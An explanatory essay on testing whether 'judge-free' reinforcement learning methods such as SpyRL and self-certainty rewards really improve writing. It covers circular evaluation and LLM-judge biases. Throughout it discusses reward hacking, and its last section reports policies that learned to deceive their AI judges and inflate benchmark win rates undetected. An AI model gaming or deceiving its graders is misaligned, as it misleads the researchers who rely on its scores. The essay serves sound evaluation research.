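# How to validate training methods that claim to need no judge

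## What it means to train and test without a judge

Judge-free training methods aim to improve a language model at open-ended tasks, such as writing stories or summarising reports, without asking a person or a second AI model whether each output is good. Late in training, a model usually produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. A short program can compute the score in mathematics and programming but not for a story, so scores for stories have mostly come from human raters or from a model that stands in for them.

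Researchers who train a model without a judge still need some measure of good writing to show that the trained model writes better than the untrained one. They usually use an AI judge, overlap with reference texts, or public votes, so their evaluation can still depend on the kind of opinion they removed from training.

### Rewards a program can check

The training technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, the policy produces an output y with some probability. A reward function gives each output a number, and training adjusts the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the goal as maximizing the average reward over prompts and sampled outputs. This goal includes no separate measure of quality, so if a trick earns a high reward, training reinforces it. Researchers call the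 result reward hacking, meaning that the score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

When answers can be checked, a model can't easily earn reward through tricks. The reward is a verifier V(x,y) that returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, attribute the success of this kind of training to V being unbiased, unlimited and nearly free.

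Stories and summaries have no V. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common, and a story has no answer key. Such tasks are common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended generation. The usual substitute for V is a judge, meaning any person, model or learned scorer whose opinion of quality serves as a reward or a grade. One common form is a reward model, which learns from human preference labels to score outputs. Another is a language model that reads the output and grades it, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the training then depends heavily on the quality of whatever applies them.

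Judge-free methods try to avoid that dependence. Wang, Shi and colleagues propose SpyRL, a game in which players run by the model vote on which of them worked from incomplete information, and the votes determine the reward. They say the reward needs no human annotation, learned reward model or external judge. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compute a reward for writing from the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to the text, and report improvements "without external supervision".

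### Quality, reward and evaluation score

The problem involves three quantities. Q(x,y) is the true quality of output y for prompt x, which nobody can compute. R(x,y) is the training reward. E(x,y) is the evaluation score, whatever the researchers measure at the end. Researchers very often summarize E as a win rate. A judge compares two models' outputs for the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the first model's output. Two equally good models should each win about half.

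Anyone who says a training method works is saying that Q rose. What they have observed is that E rose. The two are easy to run together. Motwani and colleagues define Q as a quality function and then, in their experiments, fill it in with the rubric score of a strong outside judge, GPT-5.2. Under that definition "the judge's score rose" and "quality rose" are the same sentence, and no result could ever pull them apart. (They also ran a human evaluation, which is separate evidence and much more useful here.)

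An evaluation is circular when E rises because it shares R's errors, while Q stays put. A little algebra shows how this happens. Put all three quantities on a common scale and write R = Q + a and E = Q + b, where a is the reward's error and b is the evaluation's. Suppose that, across the outputs the policy might produce for a prompt, neither error is related to quality and everything follows a joint normal distribution. Moving to outputs whose reward is one unit higher then raises quality, on average, by

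Var(Q) / Var(R)

and raises the evaluation score by

(Var(Q) + Cov(a,b)) / Var(R).

The difference is the covariance of the two errors, divided by Var(R). If the errors are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the gain in E is an accurate estimate of the gain in Q. If Var(Q) and Var(a) are both 1 and the covariance is 0.5, each unit of reward adds 0.5 to quality and 0.75 to the evaluation score, so a third of the reported gain is false. If the policy's outputs are all equally good and only the errors still vary, further training doesn't improve quality, but E still rises by 0.5 per unit of reward.

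This pattern also occurs in real training, though less cleanly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts on school mathematics problems, which have known answers. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

Stories have no correct answers to check against, and collecting more judge scores cannot make up for that. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's score into the quality of the response, an offset for the prompt, and an error that varies from response to response. The offset is fairly harmless because it applies equally to both models, but optimisation can exploit the varying error. The paper proves that scores alone cannot separate quality from the error that all the judges share, since counting any part of that shared error as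 quality leaves every score unchanged. For example, if all available judges give half a point extra for ornate endings, their scores are the same as they would be if ornate endings really made stories half a point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the set of judges or an extra assumption.

### Three claims under one name

"Judge-free" can mean that no judge is used to compute the reward. A reader can settle whether this is true by tracing where each part of the reward R comes from in the training procedure. A win rate is not evidence for or against it.

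A claim to need no judge can also mean that no judge is used anywhere in the pipeline, which is much harder to establish. The pipeline includes the training that shaped the starting model, the choice of prompts, the choice of which saved version to keep, and the final evaluation. A team might compute every reward by rule and then publish whichever of twenty saved versions GPT-4o scored highest, but it would still be using a judge to optimise, only more coarsely. Afrin and Shihab bound how far a flawed score can overstate quality when someone picks the best-scoring of K responses, and the bound grows with the square root of log K. Picking among K saved versions risks the same kind of overstatement. Supporting the claim that no judge was used anywhere requires a record of every decision along the way. Wang, Shi and colleagues do not make this claim; they graded their models with GPT-4o, with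 ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap with a reference summary) and, for creative writing, with ten doctoral students.

The remaining claim is that the gain does not depend on one judge's opinion. This claim is about Q, and inspecting the training code cannot support it. Supporting it takes several measurements whose likely errors differ. Afrin and Shihab derive a similar requirement mathematically. A single noisy stand-in for quality produces a pattern that looks exactly like an error shared by all judges, and correcting for it takes two stand-ins with unrelated errors, ideally based on different mechanisms.

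A method can satisfy any of these claims without the others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* openly takes its reward from a judge, a frozen copy of the starting model that compares outputs in pairs. Yet human evaluators chose the trained model's writing over the original's 70.5% of the time, so evidence for the gain doesn't rest on that judge alone. A method with no judge in its reward, if tested only by GPT-4o, has shown only that GPT-4o rates its outputs as better. For someone who wants to know whether the model now writes better, the claim about the gain is the most important to check, and the origin of the reward mostly helps identify which errors to look for.

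### When a judge may still do the grading

Defenders of judge-free methods can reply that they removed the judge from training because judges are costly and biased as rewards, which doesn't rule out using one for evaluation. This reply is sound when E's errors are independent of R's. For example, suppose a reward counts, by a fixed rule, how many of a report's key figures appear in a summary. Its typical error is to favor summaries stuffed with numbers. A judge that marks such summaries down does not share this error, so a rise in its score would be real evidence that the summaries had improved.

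A judge can even expose a flaw in another judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies' scores from the judge used in training rose steadily, but their scores from a stronger judge used only for evaluation eventually fell.

The reply fails when both signals depend on the same mistaken idea of good writing, which can happen even with no judge in the reward. The votes in SpyRL come from a language model, and so do GPT-4o's grades. If the votes and grades both favor vivid, confident prose, training will produce more of it, and the win rate will rise whether or not the stories improve. To check whether votes track quality, Wang, Shi and colleagues analyzed 100 games and found that players who drew more suspicion also got worse ranks from GPT-4o. They interpret this as the reward tracking actual performance. In the notation above, it is a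 correlation between R and E, which would appear whether both followed Q or both had the same error.

The standard precaution is to grade with a different model. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build its reward model and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the held-out judge. It therefore describes its results as decoupled from the training reward, but both models belong to the same company's model family. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating reports, goes further by using two different families, Claude and Llama.

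Even that gives less independence than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading judges from three different companies, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found on one set of multiple-choice questions that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Both results come from items with trusted labels, so how much errors overlap on stories is unknown, but assuming no overlap seems hard to defend.

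Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) go further in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They argue that one model's verdict on another's work is circular by construction, because both the verdict and the work are generated claims rather than observations, and that better models cannot fix this. That seems too strong, because two language models can err on different stories, and when they do, one's grade carries information about the other's work. Measuring how often this happens requires something other than language models.

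### How the evaluation signal gets into a system

Research on search engines has the fullest account of how errors come to be shared. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call an evaluation circular when the system under test has access to the signal that grades it. Builders sometimes do this on purpose, for example by using a judge to reorder search results that the same judge then scores. It also happens by accident, when the system and the judge share training data, algorithms or rules of thumb.

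When a system uses the same judge that scores it, Dietz explains in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, the score partly reflects the system's access to the judge's signal instead of relevance as people would judge it. Dietz gives a joke example: if the relevant documents are defined as the top twenty results of BM25, an old keyword-ranking formula, BM25 gets a perfect score. Dietz is also clear that judges can improve the systems that use them, since reordering results with a judge improved several search systems when people did the assessing. The circular score therefore can't show whether the real gain is large, small or absent.

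Judge-free training removes the judge from the reward, so the policy is not deliberately optimised to score well with it. The policy may still match the judge's preferences by accident, since both may have learned from much the same text, and a similar prompt can be enough to align them. A more elaborate evaluator does not remove the risk. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that whatever builders can put into an evaluator, such as a panel of judges or varied prompts, they can also put into a system and optimise against. The essay makes an exception for human judgement. That exception should be narrowed slightly to fresh judgements of the new outputs, which training cannot have used, because policies do exploit reward models, which are stored copies of past human judgements.

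### The kinds of test

Researchers have seven broad ways to obtain an E, and each brings its own errors:

- A language model compares or marks the outputs, and the researchers report a win rate or an average score.
- A reference-based metric measures how closely an output resembles a stored model answer.
- An arena, a public website, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers and ranks the models by the votes.
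- In a blind human study, recruited readers rate or compare outputs without knowing which model wrote them.
- A withheld-answer trial applies the method to problems that do have answers, hides the answers during training, and scores the model against them afterwards.
- A behavioural test checks one specific behaviour by a fixed rule that played no part in training.
- An outcome study measures whether people who use the output do better at some task of their own.

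## Where judge-free methods get their reward, and where judgement remains

Judge-free methods mostly get their reward either from a game whose rules turn the players' moves into a score or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text. No outside judge grades the output in either case, but opinions about quality can still influence the reward, and they can also enter at several other points in the training pipeline.

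### One round of SpyRL

SpyRL, which Wang and colleagues released in July 2026, adapts the party game *Who Is the Spy?*. The players are five copies of the language model in training. Software draws an input, such as a government report, and picks one player at random to be the spy. The other four, the civilians, receive the whole input. The spy receives a version with one continuous stretch blanked out, which is 20% of the text for summaries and stories. Each player then does the ordinary task, such as writing a summary. Afterwards all five, including the spy, read the outputs and vote on which player had the damaged input.

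Training uses these votes in two ways. As a detector, a player earns 1 for voting for the real spy and 0 for any other vote. As a performer, a player loses reward by attracting suspicion. Write m_u for the number of votes the spy receives, m_j for the number civilian j receives, and m_avg for the average among the four civilians. The performer rewards are

spy: −β (m_u − m_avg)

civilian j: (β/4) (m_u − m_avg) − λ (m_j − m_avg)

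where β and λ are fixed positive weights. The five rewards always add up to zero. Civilians gain together when votes fall on the spy, and a civilian who draws more votes than the other civilians pays for it.

The table shows two invented rounds, with player 3 as the spy and both weights set to 1. In round A, players 1, 2 and 4 correctly vote for player 3, while players 3 and 5 vote for player 2. In round B, the spy fills the gap with a good guess and player 2 writes something plain, so everyone except player 2 votes for player 2.

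| Player | Input | Votes in A | Performer reward in A | Votes in B | Performer reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | 0 | +1.125 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | full | 2 | −0.875 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 (spy) | masked | 3 | −2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | full | 0 | +1.125 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | full | 0 | +1.125 | 0 | +1 |

In round B, four of the five voters choose wrongly and earn nothing as detectors. Player 2, the only one to find the spy, still gets the lowest performer reward in the table.

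Being the spy is harder than being a civilian, so SpyRL subtracts a running average for each role before it updates the performers. If spies have lately averaged −2, the spy in round B counts as 2 better than usual. The trained model averaged 50.4 over seven reasoning benchmarks with this correction and 37.5 without it, which is below the untrained model's 41.4.

SpyRL also trains the two skills in turn. Detectors train until a running average of their accuracy reaches 90%, and then performers train until the detectors' error rate climbs to 40% or too many detectors abstain. When Wang and colleagues trained both at once, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 42.4 to 35.3. They attribute the drop to early detectors, whose unreliable votes give the performers misleading rewards.

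### What the spy's identity can verify

The software records who the spy was, so the detector's reward is exact. The performer's reward can't be checked this way because it depends on the detectors' votes, which are opinions. The record only separates votes for the spy from votes for civilians. Wang and colleagues mark this difference in their pseudocode, where a comment beside the vote reads "Inference based on whose output is the worst" and one beside the performer's reward reads "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

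Only the voters' opinions can make two civilians' rewards differ. The β term in the formula is the same for both, so the difference is λ times the difference in the votes they receive. A vote for a civilian is always wrong, so everything SpyRL learns by comparing civilians, who all work from the same input, comes from votes that the exact reward counts as mistakes. Those votes can still be informative, since a civilian who looks like a spy may well have written a thin summary, but knowing who the spy is can't confirm that the summary is thin.

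The detectors' prompt also guides their judgements. For stories, it lists five signs of a spy: a mismatch with the theme, shallowness, weak narrative craft, low creativity, and a poor fit with the other players' stories. At least three of these could appear in any grading rubric. Performers are prompted to use subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, so they and the detectors work from much the same idea of a good story.

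Wang and colleagues reply that an ordinary AI judge gets no feedback on whether its verdicts were right, whereas SpyRL trains its detectors on true identities. In their view, the detectors' votes should therefore come to track a real difference between informed and uninformed work, without an outside verifier. Some of the researchers' evidence supports this. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the full method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 79.5%, compared with 72.3% with untrained, frozen detectors and 71.6% with no spy in the game. So most of the gain required detectors that had trained against a real spy. This comparison covers mathematics but not writing.

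What would such training teach a detector to see? Suppose, to keep things simple, that the players write independently. A perfect detector would then vote for the player j whose output y_j has the highest ratio

p(y_j given the masked input) / p(y_j given the full input).

Any flaw that is equally common with and without the missing text cancels out of this ratio. If the model ends its stories on the same sentimental note whether or not it is given the whole prompt, masking can never train a detector to flag those endings. The same is true of flat dialogue, padding, or a summary that misreports a table from an unmasked part of the report.

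The ratio can also penalise a story for a strength. An odd and inventive reading of the prompt is more likely to come from a player who never saw the prompt properly, so a good detector should rate it as suspicious.

Real detectors are imperfect, but that doesn't make the argument work. The more training succeeds, the more detectors ignore flaws unrelated to the masking. Any votes they still cast on those flaws reflect the starting model's preferences and the criteria in the prompt, as an ordinary AI judge's would.

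How much this matters depends on the task. A good summary needs the content of the whole report, so a game about missing content tests much of what makes a summary good. The link is much weaker for stories, because a player can know the full prompt and still write a dull story. It is also unclear how much the spy knows in the story game. Wang and colleagues describe masking 20% of the writing prompt, but in the game instructions they print, the spy gets no prompt at all. In that version, a detector could do well just by spotting off-theme stories. For stories, their blind human study is better evidence than the design of the reward.

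### Confidence as a reward

Other methods use no game and reward the model for being confident in its answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call such rewards intrinsic because they come entirely from the model, unlike external rewards such as the result of running a program.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy minimisation rewards outputs whose average entropy is low. Self-certainty, a related measure, is the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the output. When a task has a short final answer, majority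 voting can also supply the reward. The model answers the same question many times and is rewarded whenever it gives its own most common answer.

None of these formulas refers to quality. A 90–10 split earns the same entropy reward whichever token has the 90.

In the simplest case, majority voting, the model earns the reward for outputs that end in its most common answer. Suppose it gives answer A 40% of the time and two other answers 30% each. In the analysis by He and colleagues, training each round to its optimum would multiply the odds of A by a fixed factor. If the factor is 3, the share of A rises from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but towards the same result. He and colleagues prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays in the majority and each update raises its probability. This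 effect, which they call sharpening, helps if A is right but does harm if A is wrong. They also extend the analysis to the confidence rewards.

He and colleagues also tested this one problem at a time, training a small model on each of 25 mathematics problems with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's top answer was correct.

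Sharpening can be useful for a while. On three mathematics benchmarks, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with the true answers, presumably because the model's most common answer was often correct. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tuned five intrinsic rewards separately, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability, and the entropy rewards produced repetition. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

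A model's self-certainty can rise while its accuracy collapses. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on self-certainty alone. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In one late answer, the model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of a number but left out 142, which it had worked out earlier as 284/2. Its self-certainty on that problem was higher than it had been at the model's best checkpoint.

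*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a related effect in programming. Training on self-certainty raised confidence in both correct and incorrect solutions and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. The reward therefore became a worse guide to correctness during training, and validating it only on the untrained model would miss this decline.

Better designs can slow the decline. Lu and colleagues rank the tokens of each answer by certainty and reward an answer only if it has higher certainty than most competing answers across most of the ranking, rather than on average. In one comparison, accuracy under this rule fell from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7% by the end of training, while accuracy under plain self-certainty fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. The new rule still uses only the model's own probabilities, so it adds no information about which answers are correct.

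The number of training problems matters too. He et al. found that majority-vote training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect one problem, while others push the answers to all problems in the same direction, for example towards a certain format or number. With N problems, the model's preference on each problem sharpens at a rate proportional to 1/N, but the shared push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With a large training set, the shared push therefore has time to outweigh the individual preferences, and in the extreme the model gives every problem the same answer.

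In Ding's simplest case, with two possible answers and three samples per problem, the shared push grows only while the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time. This is why, in theory, models that start out confident resist collapse. In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The counterpart in creative writing might be a house style that suits every prompt moderately well, though Ding's experiments don't cover writing.

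Nearly everything known about these rewards comes from mathematics and code. Majority voting counts final answers, which stories don't have, so researchers have proposed substitutes such as voting by similarity of meaning. A model's confidence can be calculated for any text, but using it to reward stories assumes that the model's most probable story is also its best. That seems doubtful, because the most probable prose is usually the most conventional.

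A good outcome does not necessarily mean the reward was good. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, yet its accuracy on two other sets of mathematics problems improved.

### Coherence and the supervision in pretraining

If a model can become more accurate without seeing any answers, the information must come from somewhere. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of where. They study methods that look for a set of answers to many questions such that each answer is predictable from the others. The coherence of a set of answers a1, a2, a3 and so on is

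log2 p(a1) + log2 p(a2 given a1) + log2 p(a3 given a1 and a2) + …

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set.

In their example, a model thinks that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise and are split evenly among four combinations of other sauces, at 17.5% each. When asked only about burgers, the model prefers mustard, at 35%, to mayonnaise, at 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent answer when the two questions are considered together.

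Qiu and colleagues show that debate between two copies of a model is an exact instance of this search, and that a method called Internal Coherence Maximization optimises a close variant. They call the search unsupervised because it uses no labels, but they call the whole pipeline semi-supervised because the probabilities come from pretraining on human text, which is treated as the supervised data in the theory.

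Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy for a family of methods that prefer answers with short descriptions. The bound is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generated the data, which is a reason to use a pretrained model to supply them. They note that the bound concerns the worst case, that a method can maximise a lower bound and still perform worse than others in practice, and that they ran no direct comparison with rival methods.

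One objection is that conspiracy theories can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that pretraining has already made most of them improbable because they conflict with so much other text, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

The answer is fairly persuasive for facts, because true statements describe one world and tend to support each other. It is hard to see why good stories would do the same. Pretraining text contains both excellent and terrible fiction, and a search for coherence across many stories could settle on whatever is typical. At best, the theory explains how a judge-free method can recover standards already present in human text. It gives no reason to think that the method is independent of human judgement.

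### An audit list for the whole pipeline

To find out where judgement enters a supposedly judge-free method, a reader can check five places.

- The starting model's earlier training. SpyRL starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and it penalises the trained model slightly for drifting away from that start. Any preferences the starting model had are therefore part of the method. Earlier training can also decide whether a reward works at all. When He and colleagues applied the same majority-vote reward to two related 1.5-billion-parameter models, the reward's accuracy stayed above 0.8 for the one with extra training on worked solutions and fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the base model. Preference labels can leave a mark too. Qiu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 by how well their coherence scores for other models' answers matched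 those models' public ratings. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the match improved most for the plain pretrained versions and least for versions that had trained on human feedback.

- The choice of data. To assemble the 32 problems with wrong majority answers, He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each candidate problem and compared the most common one with the answer key. They did this openly, as an experiment. But it means that a reward with no labels in it can run on a training set that someone chose with labels. A team working on stories could do the same by keeping only the prompts on which an AI judge liked the results.

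- The criteria in the prompts. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, had a model mark its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They tried four marking prompts. The model learned to fool the three less explicit ones, and only the most explicit held up, with a gain of about 20%, similar to training with a program that checked the arithmetic. They arrived at that prompt by revising the wording to reduce false passes. In Countdown a program can identify a false pass. For stories, somebody would have to decide what counts as one.

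- The reward itself. A method can remove the outside judge and keep an inside one. The marker in the experiments by Simonds and colleagues was a frozen copy of the model in training. It needed no answer key and no second company's model, yet its verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" was the whole reward.

- The choice of checkpoint and settings. Lu and colleagues report rival methods at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out problems, which takes an answer key to find. Chosen this way, the self-certainty model averaged 43.46% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 39.18% before training, although the same reward had driven accuracy on held-out problems to zero by the end of a run. In their experiments on unlabelled test questions, by contrast, they fixed the evaluation steps in advance. The choice can account for a large part of a gain. When Qiu and colleagues optimised coherence on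 school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 24.86% to 35.58% by the final round, but picking the best round of each run with the answers in hand would have given 45.90%. They suggest stopping early when accuracy or readability starts to decline, which assumes that someone can measure it. With stories, whoever decides when to stop has to judge the stories.

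## Grading the result with a language model

Researchers usually test a newly trained writing model by having another language model compare its outputs with those of some other model. This is much cheaper than asking people. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that three human raters per answer would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500.

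### From two outputs to a win rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early account of grading with a language model, describes two main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Pairwise comparison detects smaller differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but its scores can shift when the judge changes.

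AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, limit the number of pairs by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. Arena-Hard-V2 has 500 hard prompts, such as software and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing prompts. For the hard prompts, the judge is instructed to write its own answer first, compare both models' answers with it, and then give one of five verdicts, ranging from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other, with a tie in the middle.

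Many judges favor whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so evaluators run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge always picked the first answer and the trained model's output always came first, the model's win rate would be 100%. Running both orders makes it 50%, which is the right result because the judge's choices don't depend on the quality of the answers.

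Judging 250 prompts in two orders gives 500 verdicts. If the trained model wins 280, ties 40 and loses 180, and a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (280 + 20) / 500, or 60%.

Arena-Hard can also apply style control, which uses a regression to estimate how strongly differences in length, headings, lists and bold type predict the judge's verdicts. The benchmark then removes their estimated contribution from the win rate it reports. This adjusts only for the features included in the regression.

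Testing a training method requires comparing the trained model with the model it started from, either head to head or by measuring both models' win rates against the same baseline. Without this comparison, a high win rate for the trained model may just mean that the starting model was already good.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is the bias with the most recent research behind it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. Even so, all eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced this gap by 0.094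 places.

Other studies found no consistent self-preference. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Two further models decided which answers were equal in quality, and their decisions matched human groupings 79.8% of the time on deliberately hard cases. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that style would not affect the scores. The models showed no self-preference when grading blind, but they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

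The effects for whole model families are smaller. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges raised the win rates of smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with other judges, while a Qwen judge lowered the Qwen model's win rate by 2.8 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to subtract real differences in quality and found no family effect.

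The studies probably disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Ansari and colleagues hold the answer fixed, so a model gets no credit for writing well. But a judge that gives higher scores to thorough, heavily structured answers, and also writes them, will appear to favour itself even if it can't identify its own answers. The effect went away when Chae and colleagues removed style from the task, which fits this explanation.

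A grader's fixed preference for one model's prose does little harm in a before-and-after test. If GPT-4o overrates the prose of SpyRL's Qwen model, it does so both before and after training. Biases are dangerous when they concern features that training can change.

The best-known bias of language-model judges is toward length. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites findings that judges prefer longer outputs, and outputs with lists, regardless of quality. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. If a training method happens to lengthen stories, this bias would favor the trained model over the untrained one.

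Predictability may matter more for judge-free training. Ansari and colleagues also cite evidence that language models rate low-perplexity text, meaning text to which they assign high probability, more highly than people do. Rewards based on a model's confidence push it towards such text, which is also likely to be predictable to a judge trained on similar writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists a related finding, that judges favour models that behave like themselves. Its experiment records the probability each judge assigns to each answer so that the effect of predictability can be separated out. A team testing a confidence reward could do the same.

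Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's high agreement with people, which researchers often cite in its defense, is weak support. If a judge agrees with the true labels 85% of the time, the other 15% could all be errors in one direction, so the judge could put a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. Two models could then need to differ by more than 30 points before their ranking was safe. A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker support. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, ran two small judges three times on each of 300 answers. The judges repeated their exact scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but their correlations with human ratings were only 0.275 and 0.340. The judges were old and the answers came from the tiny GPT-2, so these numbers mean little for current judges.

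A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades multiple-choice answers against its own, and every model it grades gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some more. The judge marks each extra correct answer wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers. Their proof doesn't cover stories, but a judge could similarly penalise a writer for doing something well that the judge can't recognise, so a real improvement would lower the score.

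### Policies that learned to deceive their judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, March 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how optimisation affects a judge's scores. The study used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as its "gold-standard" judge and defined quality as the score that model gave, from 0 to 9.

The gold judge first scored outputs to create about 164,000 training examples. The researchers used these to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the gold judge's scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote an analysis first, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's written reasoning. The small judges then supplied the reward for training three policies for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold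 judge scored each policy on 1,000 prompts that the policy had not trained on.

Training with non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Penalizing drift from the starting model did not prevent it, nor did giving the judge rubrics written by the gold judge.

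With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that all of them used the same strategy to deceive the judge into giving a high score without doing the task well. Anyone looking only at the scores would have missed this and concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem. The judge's instructions already warned about outputs designed to win high scores. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

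The small judges' accuracy did not predict the difference. On a fixed test set, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gold scores fell for policies trained with the non-reasoning judge and rose for policies trained with the reasoning judge. Agreement on existing outputs is weak evidence of how accurately a judge will score outputs from a policy trained to score well with it.

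Liu and colleagues next tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and it scored 89.6% on creative writing. They also trained a second Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs. This policy also relied on deception and did even better. The table gives win rates in percent against the baselines, which were Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts.

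| Model | Creative writing, style control | Creative writing, no control | Hard prompts, style control | Hard prompts, no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a comparing judge | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |

This result undermines several standard precautions. The policy in the first row was trained on scores from a small Qwen judge, but on Arena-Hard a different model judged it, using pairwise comparisons and prompts from a different source. The evaluation still had the flaw that the policy had learned to exploit. Style control didn't fix this. It lowered the second policy's scores only to about the level of o3, and it raised the first policy's scores, presumably because the deception did not depend on length or formatting.

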